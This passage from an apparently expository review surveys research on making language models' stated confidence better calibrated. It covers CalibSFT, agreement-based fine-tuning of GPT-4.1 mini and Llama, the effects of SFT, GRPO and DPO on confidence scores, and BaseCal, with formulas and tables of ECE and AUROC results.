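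On medical exam questions from MedQA, training on TriviaQA lowered the Llama 3 model's ECE from 0.448 to 0.115 and raised its AUROC from 0.508 to 0.665. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, its AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.639, but its ECE did not improve (0.282 before and 0.293 after). Both AUROCs were far below the 0.859 it reached on TriviaQA, where the test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions.

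The training is also slow, with each run taking seven days on a single GPU of the type Li and colleagues used. ConfTuner computes the loss for all possible numbers at once, while reinforcement learning computes a reward only for the number the model writes.

### Models that rarely state low confidence

If a model almost never states low confidence, reinforcement learning has few chances to reward it for doing so. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten answers to each of a large set of mathematics questions from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. For all three models, fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5, and the stated values were concentrated at a few high numbers even when the answers were wrong. They call this starting distribution the model's confidence prior.

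They show why training has trouble changing it. Let *f*ᵢ be the logit of the *i*-th possible number, *q*ᵢ its probability, *r*ᵢ the expected reward for writing it and *J* the average expected reward over all the numbers. Then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial f_i} = q_i\,(r_i - J)$$

The gradient toward a better number is proportional to the probability the model already gives that number. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being correct, and the model writes 0.95 with probability 0.99 and 0.30 with probability 0.01. With the negative Brier score as the reward, the gradient for 0.30 is about 0.004. If the model wrote the two numbers equally often, the gradient would be about 0.106, roughly 25 times as large.

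The formula also applies to ConfTuner, whose loss is this average reward with the sign reversed. Computing the average over all the numbers removes sampling noise, but a number with a tiny probability still gets a tiny gradient. This may be one reason Qwen remained so overconfident on its own training dataset, though Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own grade (1 if correct, 0 if incorrect). If 60% of the answers to a question are correct, the correct ones get a target of 0.8 and the incorrect ones 0.3. The average target still equals the success rate, since 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6.

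The model solves many questions every time or never, so without further selection, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 1. CalibSFT therefore draws 349 answers for each of 100 target values. The model learns to write the target confidence for all of these answers, but to imitate the reasoning of only the correct ones.

Wang and colleagues tested CalibSFT on Qwen3-8B with five reinforcement-learning methods. These included Rewarding Doubt, which they applied after reinforcement learning for accuracy, and RLCR, which rewards correctness and subtracts the Brier score. The training questions were all mathematical. The table gives averages over eight mathematical test sets and eight others:

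| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.169 | 0.811 | 0.240 | 0.699 |
| CalibSFT, then Rewarding Doubt | 0.143 | 0.870 | 0.189 | 0.739 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

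Starting from CalibSFT improved the average ECE and AUROC of all five methods on both groups of test sets. It also made the models' stated confidences more varied. On the mathematical sets, the three most common numbers made up 92% of stated confidences after Rewarding Doubt alone, but only 24% when CalibSFT came first.

Outside mathematics, CalibSFT by itself made the ranking worse, lowering the AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612, even though it cut the ECE by almost half. Reinforcement learning afterwards more than reversed the loss in ranking with four of the five methods. Calibration didn't improve everywhere either, as the ECE was lower in only 61 of 80 combinations of method and dataset. On the fairly easy MATH-500, for example, adding CalibSFT to Rewarding Doubt raised the ECE from 0.151 to 0.170.

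Other papers report the same problem. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that RLCR and three similar methods, which reward each answer separately, still left most stated confidences high. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a failed attempt to fine-tune Gemma 3 4B on its agreement across samples. The original plan kept only questions that the model's most common answer got right, so nearly all the targets were high and the model had no low-confidence examples to learn from. A follow-up run raised the AUROC on MMLU from 0.535 to 0.616, while a version with shuffled targets scored 0.523.

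Even the best combinations leave errors that a regression could reduce. After CalibSFT and Rewarding Doubt, Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.779 but an ECE of 0.323 on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure people and things. It answered only 21% of these questions correctly, and its mathematical training had not taught it how low its confidence should be there. Wang and colleagues write that rescaling a stated confidence takes extra queries or an extra pass through the model, but a regression like Gupta's needs only some graded answers from the new task.

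## The same fine-tuning on an open and a closed model

Kapoor et al., Li et al. and Wang et al. all fine-tuned open-weight models, so their results don't show whether a closed-weight model would learn as well. In 2025, three researchers applied the same fine-tuning method to the open-weight Llama-3.1-70B and OpenAI's closed-weight GPT-4.1 mini.

GPT-4.1 mini was fine-tuned through OpenAI's online service and Llama through Fireworks AI's. Fireworks AI's guide is titled *Supervised Fine-Tuning (SFT) with LoRA*, so the Llama runs probably used LoRA. Outsiders cannot see how OpenAI's service changes a model. GPT-4.1 mini was trained for ten passes through the examples and Llama for five. The training data was made the same way for both models, but the training method may have differed.

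### How the targets are made

Each training example pairs a question with a short reply that gives an answer and a confidence from 0 to 1. To choose the confidence, the researchers sampled ten answers to the question and computed the agreement *s*, the share of samples that gave the most common answer. They then looked up how often the most common answer was correct among all questions in the dataset with that agreement. Calling this accuracy *a*(*s*), the target is

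$$\hat{c} = a(s) + \varepsilon$$

where *ε* is random noise between −0.05 and 0.05. In the researchers' example, eight of ten samples agree on a question from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. If such questions are right only 35% of the time, the model learns to state a confidence between 0.30 and 0.40 for its most common answer.

The samples often agreed completely, even on questions the model got wrong. The researchers dropped many of the questions with full agreement so that questions with less agreement made up more of the data. This avoids the problem Wang and colleagues describe, where a model has too few examples of low confidence to learn from.

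The recipe needs only text and an answer key, so it can be used on a closed model, but it takes a lot of sampling. For GPT-4.1 mini, the researchers sampled ten responses to each of about 25,700 questions and got 4,800 training examples, with 2,000 each from MMLU-Pro and GSM8K and 800 from TriviaQA.

### Results on the training subjects

The researchers first trained and tested each model on one dataset at a time, always with new questions for the test:

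| Questions | ECE, GPT-4.1 mini | ECE, Llama | AUROC, GPT-4.1 mini | AUROC, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.61 → 0.05 | 0.54 → 0.06 | 0.52 → 0.68 | 0.51 → 0.73 |
| GSM8K | 0.75 → 0.04 | 0.66 → 0.04 | 0.53 → 0.76 | 0.62 → 0.83 |
| TriviaQA | 0.41 → 0.08 | 0.27 → 0.11 | 0.75 → 0.83 | 0.73 → 0.74 |

The two models improved by similar amounts. Averaged over the three datasets, AUROC rose by 0.16 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.15 for Llama, and their final ECEs were 0.06 and 0.07, respectively. Training on all three datasets together gave similar results.

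GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy hardly changed. It stayed at 21% on GSM8K and rose from 30% to 33% on MMLU-Pro and from 49% to 50% on TriviaQA. Llama's accuracy rose from 38% to 45% on MMLU-Pro and changed by at most one point on the other two benchmarks. The gain on MMLU-Pro may come from the answers in the training examples, since the most common of ten answers is often better than a single sample.

The ECE values before training are large partly because the researchers dropped questions with full agreement, which removed many that the models could answer. GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer was right on 46% of all the GSM8K questions but on only 23% of those in the test set. Its average stated confidence on the test set must have been about 0.96, so its ECE on the full dataset would have been nearer 0.5 than 0.75. That is still very poor, and the choice of harder questions cannot explain the better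 ranking after training.

The researchers also measured how much the stated confidence reveals about whether an answer is correct. Let *H*(*Z*) be the entropy of correctness, which is highest when half the answers are right, and *H*(*Z* | *B*) the entropy that remains once one knows which bin the confidence falls in. The share of the uncertainty that the confidence removes is

$$\frac{H(Z) - H(Z \mid B)}{H(Z)}$$

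On GSM8K, this share rose from 0.00 to 0.16 for GPT-4.1 mini and from 0.02 to 0.27 for Llama. So even with an AUROC of 0.83, most of the uncertainty about individual answers remains.

It is fairer to compare the tuned models with the sample agreement they learned from. On the same test sets, agreement among GPT-4.1 mini's ten samples had AUROCs of 0.71 on MMLU-Pro, 0.80 on GSM8K and 0.79 on TriviaQA. With one reply instead of ten, the tuned GPT-4.1 mini came within 0.04 of these AUROCs on MMLU-Pro and GSM8K and exceeded the one on TriviaQA. The tuned Llama's AUROCs were 0.03 to 0.07 lower than those of its own sample agreement.

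### A regression inside the labels

Converting agreement to accuracy is a form of regression. Like isotonic regression, it replaces each raw score with an average outcome, but the averages need not rise with the score. Ten samples give at most ten levels of agreement, so the fitted function for each dataset is a table with at most ten entries. The model then learns to write the corrected score.

To measure the effect of converting agreement to accuracy, the researchers also trained on raw agreement. The conversion lowered the ECE by 0.27 and left the AUROC unchanged, so it accounts for much of the improvement in calibration. The ranking improved because the model learned during training to tell questions with high agreement from those with low agreement.

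The calibration of the raw agreement scores explains the size of the effect. GPT-4.1 mini's scores had ECEs of 0.32, 0.33 and 0.16 on the three test sets, so a model that learned to state these scores perfectly would have been just as overconfident. Llama's scores were better calibrated, with ECEs of 0.15, 0.23 and 0.03, so the conversion had almost nothing to correct on TriviaQA.

Some researchers want a model to state its raw agreement. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained models to add phrases such as "possible" or "very likely" to an answer according to how many other samples were consistent with it. The training needs no answer key. On PopQA, it raised OLMo2 13B's score for how well the wording matched the agreement from 0.52 to 0.78, where 0.5 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Wording that is faithful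 to the model's own distribution of answers can still mislead a user about correctness. Under their scheme, an answer with an agreement of 0.8 is "quite likely", though in the MMLU-Pro example it would be right only 35% of the time.

The ablation also suggests that the conversion could be done after training. One could train a model to state its agreement and then fit a regression to its stated confidence, as Gupta did with support tickets. The ranking would probably be just as good, and the user could refit the regression for a new subject without retraining the model. The advantage of putting the conversion in the labels is that anyone who reads the reply sees the corrected confidence without further processing.

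Labels of this kind also limit what the model can learn. Within a dataset, questions with the same agreement get the same target, apart from the noise, whether the model's answer is right or wrong. Kapoor and colleagues instead graded each answer separately, which rewards a model for spotting confident mistakes. A model trained on the agreement-based labels can still rank answers slightly better than the labels do, because ten samples give only a rough estimate of how often the model would repeat an answer, and training on many questions averages out some of the error.

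The noise in the targets was meant to make the stated values more varied, and it did. Without it, the tuned GPT-4.1 mini wrote a small set of values close to its training targets. Noise of this size would add only about 0.0008 to the Brier score if the model reproduced it in full. But random variation carries no information about which answers are right, so more distinct values do not by themselves mean better ranking.

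*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports a follow-up run on Gemma 3 4B with unbalanced targets. Each target depended on how many of ten samples were correct, and for 85% of the questions the count was either zero or ten. The tuned model's AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.554 to 0.774, but it gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Answers at 5% were right 22% of the time, and those at 95% were right 77% of the time. Accuracy also fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. This was a single exploratory run on a much smaller model, so the lack of balance may not be the only reason for the difference.

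### New subjects

The researchers took the models trained on all three datasets and tested them on three other datasets. Their version of TruthfulQA offers two options per question, one true and one a common misconception. MetaMedQA has medical questions, and the right choice for some of them is "none of the above" or "I don't know". LegalBench tests legal reasoning.

| Questions | ECE, GPT-4.1 mini | ECE, Llama | AUROC, GPT-4.1 mini | AUROC, Llama |
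|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.08 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.66 → 0.67 |
| MetaMedQA | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.27 → 0.09 | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.54 → 0.71 |
| LegalBench | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.34 → 0.08 | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.60 → 0.64 |

Ranking improved in all six cases, but mostly by less than on the training subjects. Calibration improved on the medical and legal questions and got worse on TruthfulQA for both models.

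This is probably because TruthfulQA was much easier than the training data. Both models answered about 80% of its questions correctly, while GPT-4.1 mini answered between 21% and 49% of the test questions from the training subjects correctly. Training that lowers confidence to suit hard questions makes a model underconfident on easy ones. The number of options may matter too. A confidence of 0.3 is often sensible with ten options, but it would almost always be too low with two, where a random choice is right half the time. A regression on some graded TruthfulQA answers could correct the underconfidence and keep the better ranking.

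Training on a single dataset transferred less well. After training on TriviaQA alone, GPT-4.1 mini's AUROC on MMLU-Pro rose from 0.53 to 0.55, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 21% to 6%, the largest loss in the study. The stable accuracy reported above therefore holds for the subjects in the training data. Anyone who trains on a narrow set of questions should check accuracy on other tasks as well as the confidence scores.

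Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, offer an explanation for why transfer is limited. They trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. A question's accuracy here is the probability the model gives to the correct option. They compared the trained confidence with this accuracy and with a measure of how concentrated the model's choices are:

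$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

*H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the *M* options. Consistency and accuracy can differ greatly. If a model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.97 and the other three options, including the correct one, 0.01 each, its consistency is 0.88 and its accuracy is 0.01.

On arithmetic questions similar to the training data, the confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical topics missing from its training data, its confidence correlated more with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model was far too confident on many medical questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. When Yax and colleagues tested models trained on arithmetic on science or medicine, the models' confidence also tracked consistency.

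Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the nearest training questions, measured with text embeddings, the closer the trained confidence was to consistency rather than accuracy. Confidence began to track consistency early in training, and accuracy later and only on questions near the training data. Models seem to learn a general way to report how consistent their answers are, plus some knowledge of which kinds of question they get wrong among those similar to the training data.

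This happened even though Yax and colleagues used actual accuracy as the target. The targets for GPT-4.1 mini and Llama were computed from agreement, so their training did even less to encourage learning anything else. Their confidence on a new subject is probably informative to the extent that their settled answers on that subject are correct, and it is unlikely to reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. Yax and colleagues tested only fairly small models that answered without reasoning, so larger ones may do better.

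### Rating one answer and comparing two

The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 mini and Llama on a second task, in which the model sees two questions and predicts which one it is more likely to answer correctly. The target is the question with the higher agreement, so creating the labels requires no answer key.

One might expect a model that can do one task to do the other, since comparing two questions amounts to rating both and choosing the higher number. The table shows the AUROC of stated confidence on the new subjects after training on rating single answers, on comparing two questions, or on both tasks:

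| Model and questions | Untrained | Rating | Comparing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, TruthfulQA | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, MetaMedQA | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, LegalBench | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Llama, MetaMedQA | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Llama, LegalBench | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

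Training on comparisons improved ratings little or not at all. It could hardly have improved calibration, because the comparison examples contain no numbers, but it is more surprising that ranking did not improve.

Transfer in the other direction was also weak. GPT-4.1 mini trained on ratings was no better than the untrained model at picking the question with the higher agreement, and on LegalBench its success rate fell from 0.55 to 0.50. But when it was scored on picking the question it answered correctly, its success rate on MetaMedQA rose from 0.66 to 0.74.

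The researchers conclude that the models learn the two tasks as separate routines. The format may contribute, since the model writes an answer before its confidence in the rating task, but makes its choice before writing either answer in the comparison task. ConfTuner's AUROC also fell when Li and colleagues asked for the confidence before the answer.

Training on both tasks gave the best ratings in five of the six rows. Compared with training on ratings alone, it raised the AUROC across the three new datasets from 0.73 to 0.76 for GPT-4.1 mini and from 0.70 to 0.74 for Llama. Llama's ECE fell to 0.05 on MetaMedQA and 0.03 on LegalBench but stayed at 0.18 on TruthfulQA. If the researchers pooled the two training sets, the model also saw more examples, which could explain part of the small gains. Training on both tasks also improved GPT-4.1 mini's comparisons but made Llama's slightly worse.

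*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* reports more successful transfer. Training Llama-3.1-8B to decide whether to answer a question or delegate it, using only those two labels, also improved the model's stated confidence. The test compared stated confidence with the model's uncertainty over the answer options rather than with correctness, so the result is evidence that the model reported its own uncertainty better, but only indirect evidence that it knew when it was wrong. Deciding whether to delegate a single question may also be more like rating confidence than choosing between two questions is.

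For most purposes, a user doesn't need the comparison task, because a model trained on ratings can rate two answers separately. Comparisons may be mainly useful as extra training data, since their labels require only samples.

### What closed weights did and did not prevent

GPT-4.1 mini learned about as well as Llama on the training subjects. On new subjects, Llama ended up better calibrated on medical and legal questions, while GPT-4.1 mini kept the higher AUROC on TruthfulQA and MetaMedQA. The study compared only one model of each kind, so these differences could come from the models' size and earlier training, the two services, or the test questions, which the researchers selected separately for each model. The study shows that a closed model can learn to state much better confidence from a few thousand examples, but it can't show that open and closed models are equally trainable in general.

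The method worked on GPT-4.1 mini because the text of the training examples contains everything the model needs to learn. ConfTuner's loss needs the probability of every number the model might write, and the penalty that Kapoor and colleagues used needs the original model's token probabilities, so neither would work with a service that accepts only examples of the desired output. The obstacle for closed models is therefore access to training, not an inability to learn. That access can also end, and OpenAI plans to stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs from its remaining customers on January 6, 2027.

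## How ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change confidence

After pretraining, developers mostly train models to follow instructions or to do a particular job, and the models' confidence scores change as a side effect.

### One model trained in three ways

Xie and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct in three ways on the same 5,000 examples for each of seven tasks. They trained one copy with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of the answers in the examples.

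Another was trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each question (eight in this case), and a program gives each a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

The last copy was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. The preferred answers were the ones used for SFT. The rejected answers were wrong labels or, for written answers, an empty string.

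The confidence scores were the ones described in the first section: the chosen label's share of the probability for four labelling tasks, and the probability of "Yes" for GSM8K and two versions of TriviaQA. These are the averages over the seven tasks:

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
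| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. Both did much worse than SFT, but compared with the starting model, only DPO's AUROC fell, and both methods lowered the ECE. They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy for a model that nearly always claims certainty. Higher accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because on TriviaQA without retrieved documents, GRPO lowered the ECE from 0.255 to 0.191 while accuracy rose by only 0.2 percentage points. The confidence scores there were still close to 0 or 1, but after GRPO the jump from 0 to 1 came where accuracy was about 50% instead of about 25%.

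Qwen3-4B-Instruct had also been trained with GRPO before the experiment, as the last step of its original training. The nearly unchanged AUROC may therefore only mean that more GRPO made little difference. The experiment is stronger evidence that SFT can repair a model's confidence after reinforcement learning than that reinforcement learning damages confidence.

A regression might also have corrected some of the miscalibration. On BoolQ, Xie and colleagues sorted the starting model's answers into ten equal groups by confidence. Nine groups had an average confidence of 1.000, although their accuracy ranged from 65% to 99.7%. Most of the ranking information was in differences too small to show in three decimals, and Platt scaling on the log-odds could have spread these scores out. The paper doesn't include a comparison with Platt scaling, so the rise in AUROC is the stronger evidence, as it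 was for ConfTuner.

For GSM8K and TriviaQA, the training data included the model's own answers, marked "Yes" if right and "No" if wrong, much like the graded answers Kapoor and colleagues trained on. The four label tasks test ordinary fine-tuning more directly, because SFT trained the model only on the correct labels. On those tasks, the average AUROC rose from 0.795 to 0.857 and the ECE fell from 0.165 to 0.022.

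### Why rewards sharpen probabilities

Xie and colleagues explain the difference by what each method optimizes. SFT minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer in the example. Suppose that among questions the model cannot tell apart, 60% have the answer A and 40% have B, and the model gives A a probability of *q*. The expected loss is

$$-0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q)$$

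which is lowest at *q* = 0.6. This is the log loss, a proper scoring rule, so the model does best by matching the frequencies in the data.

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the expected reward is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

which is highest at *q* = 1. It equals one minus the expected absolute error from the first section, and it has the same flaw. The model earns the most by always giving the likelier answer, however slight its advantage.

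Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, give the usual objective for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward *r* reflects people's preferences:

$$E[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here π is the model's distribution over answers, and the second term measures its distance from the reference model. The best distribution is proportional to π_ref(*y*)·exp(*r*(*y*)/β). In the example, A has an average reward of 0.6 and B has 0.4, so training multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.2/β). With β = 0.2, a reference probability of 0.6 becomes 0.80. Xie and colleagues set β to 0.001, which would multiply the odds by e²⁰⁰. The formula is only a rough guide because GRPO rescales rewards within each group,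 but a penalty this small would do little to prevent overconfidence.

DPO sharpens probabilities by another route. If people prefer one answer to another with probability *P*, the DPO loss is lowest when training has multiplied the odds between the two answers by

$$\left(\frac{P}{1-P}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With *P* = 0.6 and the β of 0.05 that Xie and colleagues used for DPO, the factor is about 3,300. Two answers that started equally likely would end with probabilities of 0.9997 and 0.0003. In their data the correct answer was always the preferred one, so widening the gap always lowered the loss, however wide it already was. Xiao and colleagues call the general effect preference collapse, and argue that it extends to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts almost all its probability on one option whether or not it is right.

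The argument for SFT also has limits. Matching frequencies in the training data guarantees calibration only on questions like those in the training data. Xie and colleagues trained and tested on the same benchmarks, so their ECE of 0.034 is weak evidence of how well calibrated the model would be on an unfamiliar task.

The argument also assumes that the model cannot memorize its examples. Over many passes through the data, a model can memorize each label and assign it a probability near 1, which lowers the training loss but not the loss on new questions. Xie and colleagues trained for only about one and a half passes.

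Finally, SFT fits the probability of the exact text in the examples. This matches the probability of being correct when the answer is a label, but not when it is free text, because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. The wording of the training solutions also affected accuracy. Training on GSM8K's published solutions lowered Qwen's accuracy on that benchmark from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on the model's own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%.

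### Fine-tuning on free-text tasks

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested what SFT does to confidence in free-text answers. It covered six models, from the small BART and Flan-T5 to Qwen2.5 14B, and three tasks: English-to-Afrikaans translation, SQuAD questions and GSM8K. It compared twelve confidence scores, based on token probabilities or on how much repeated outputs differ. Of the 216 combinations of score, task and model, SFT made the score worse in 112 (43 significantly) and better in 104 (47 significantly).

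The paper calls the property it measures calibration, but its metric, the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), measures ranking. One discards the outputs in order of confidence, lowest first, and tracks the average quality of those that remain. The area under this curve (AUC) is then compared with the areas for a random order and for an ideal one:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{conf}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

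Suppose four answers, from most to least confident, are right, wrong, right and wrong. As they are discarded, least confident first, the accuracy of the rest goes from 0.50 to 0.67, 0.50 and 1.00, an average of 0.67. The ideal order averages 0.79 and a random one 0.50, so the PRR is about 0.57. Like AUROC, the PRR depends only on the order of the scores. The 112 declines therefore mean that discrimination got worse, while the ECE may have risen or fallen.

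The nearly even split between better and worse is also partly an artefact of how the scores are signed. For some of the twelve, such as the entropy of the token probabilities, a higher value means less confidence. The paper doesn't reverse the sign of these scores, so an improvement in their ranking counts as a decline. On SQuAD, for instance, SFT changed BART's PRR by +0.626 for average token probability and by −0.638 for token entropy, although the two measure nearly the same thing.

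Four of the scores are token-probability measures for which a higher value clearly means more confidence. With all four, ranking improved in the same 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task and got worse in the other five, four of which were on GSM8K. These results are more favourable to SFT than the headline figures, but the starting point was low because some models had not learned to do the task at all before training.

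Comparing the first pass through the data with the last avoids that problem. In this comparison, SFT made 110 of the 216 combinations worse, but only two significantly, and the sign problem affects this count as well. The PRR could still change abruptly between passes, with drops of up to 0.290. Which score ranked outputs best also changed during training, so it makes sense to choose the score after training.

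From one pass to the next, the average token probability rose for 51% to 68% of outputs, depending on the model and task. On SQuAD and GSM8K, the answer did not improve in most of these cases. A general rise in the scores doesn't affect the PRR, but a regression fitted before the training would be out of date and need refitting, even if the ranking has improved.

### Base models and their instruction-tuned versions

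A base model has only had pretraining. Developers turn it into an assistant by instruction tuning, often followed by preference training or reinforcement learning. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 500 requests to a voice assistant. The models had to name the intent of each request from a set of 60, and the confidence score was the probability of the text they wrote.

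| Model | Accuracy, base → tuned | ECE, base → tuned | Brier score, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.234 → 0.342 | 0.074 → 0.124 | 0.148 → 0.155 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.496 → 0.580 | 0.098 → 0.207 | 0.189 → 0.259 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.622 → 0.650 | 0.220 → 0.085 | 0.228 → 0.212 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.694 → 0.624 | 0.173 → 0.066 | 0.153 → 0.160 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.158 → 0.296 | 0.157 → 0.179 | 0.153 → 0.218 |
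| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.604 → 0.438 | 0.380 → 0.448 | 0.324 → 0.370 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.688 → 0.642 | 0.396 → 0.329 | 0.316 → 0.305 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.650 → 0.622 | 0.171 → 0.249 | 0.188 → 0.251 |

The ECE got worse in five pairs and better in three, and its average hardly changed (0.209 before and 0.211 after). The Brier score got worse in six pairs.

Some of the base models' scores were too low, so these figures don't measure only overconfidence. The base Llama-3.1-8B was right 68.8% of the time, so overconfidence alone could produce an ECE of at most 0.312, but its actual ECE was 0.396. A base model's scores may be low because it spreads its probability over many possible continuations, and multiplying token probabilities also lowers the scores of longer labels. Instruction tuning can correct this underconfidence and still make a model overconfident elsewhere.

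The evidence of overconfidence is clearer on trivia. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the average token probability of TriviaQA answers to measure confidence at three released stages of Olmo2-7B's training. The ECE was 0.163 after SFT, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after the final reinforcement learning. It was 0.027 when the base model scored the final model's answers instead. Much of the increase therefore seems to have happened by the end of SFT, which the contrast between SFT and reinforcement learning would not predict. But this SFT was general instruction training, so the argument that training matches observed frequencies did not apply to trivia questions.

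### Restoring calibration with more fine-tuning

Xiao and colleagues repair a model after preference training by fine-tuning it again. They trained four models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and two other datasets, using the ordinary SFT loss on the letter of the correct option. A further term that penalized miscalibration made little difference here, so they left it out. The table gives the ECE on new questions from the same datasets and on ARC Challenge, which was not in the training data:

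| Model | Same datasets: before | Temperature | Fine-tuned | ARC: before | Temperature | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

Fine-tuning had the lowest ECE for every model on the training datasets. On ARC, temperature scaling did slightly better for two of the four models, with a fraction of the compute. Xiao and colleagues don't report AUROC, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning also made the models better at giving correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones.

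The fine-tuned models kept their quality as assistants. GPT-4 preferred their replies to those of the original models 46% to 62% of the time. The starting ECEs may not be typical, though. Xiao and colleagues chose models with notably poor calibration and excluded the official Llama-3.1-8B because its calibration was already decent.

A second version of the method also trains on the text of the questions. It raised accuracy much more on the training datasets, from 62% to 83% for the Llama model, but only from 78% to 80% on ARC. Xiao and colleagues added the calibration term in this version because they expected higher accuracy to worsen calibration. Their ablation gives little support for the term. For three of the four models, it barely changed the ECE and lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points. For the fourth, Vicuna, it lowered the ECE from 0.122 to 0.047, but accuracy fell from 83%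 to 60%.

Their theory holds that a model above some level of accuracy cannot be perfectly calibrated. This seems wrong for the usual ECE, because giving every answer the same confidence can reduce ECE to zero, as in the ten-answer example. A trade-off between accuracy and calibration may exist for a particular training method, but fitting a regression after training avoids it.

### Borrowing the base model's confidence

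Tan and colleagues leave the assistant unchanged and take the confidence score from its base model. In the simpler version of their method, BaseCal-ReEval, the assistant writes an answer *y* to a question *x*, and the base model reads both. The score is the average probability that the base model gives to the *T* tokens of the answer:

$$c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

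This takes an extra pass through a second model. BaseCal-Proj avoids that pass by learning a linear map from the assistant's last-layer activations to the base model's, and then applying the base model's output layer. Training the map takes up to 10,000 questions but no grades, because the targets are the base model's activations.

The table gives the ECE averaged over the 7- or 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Olmo2. The raw score is the assistant's own average token probability, and the temperature was fitted to graded answers from the same dataset.

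| Questions | Raw score | BaseCal-ReEval | BaseCal-Proj | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.242 | 0.057 | 0.070 | 0.047 |
| Natural Questions | 0.483 | 0.264 | 0.286 | 0.084 |
| WebQuestions | 0.399 | 0.181 | 0.195 | 0.078 |
| SQuAD | 0.524 | 0.277 | 0.320 | 0.082 |
| MMLU | 0.204 | 0.041 | 0.058 | 0.143 |

Both versions improved greatly on the raw score without using any grades. Larger models did better. BaseCal-ReEval's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.112 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 0.044 for the 72-billion-parameter one. But the base models were well calibrated only on TriviaQA and MMLU. On Natural Questions and SQuAD, their scores had an ECE above 0.26, and confidence adjusted with a temperature fitted to grades was far better calibrated.

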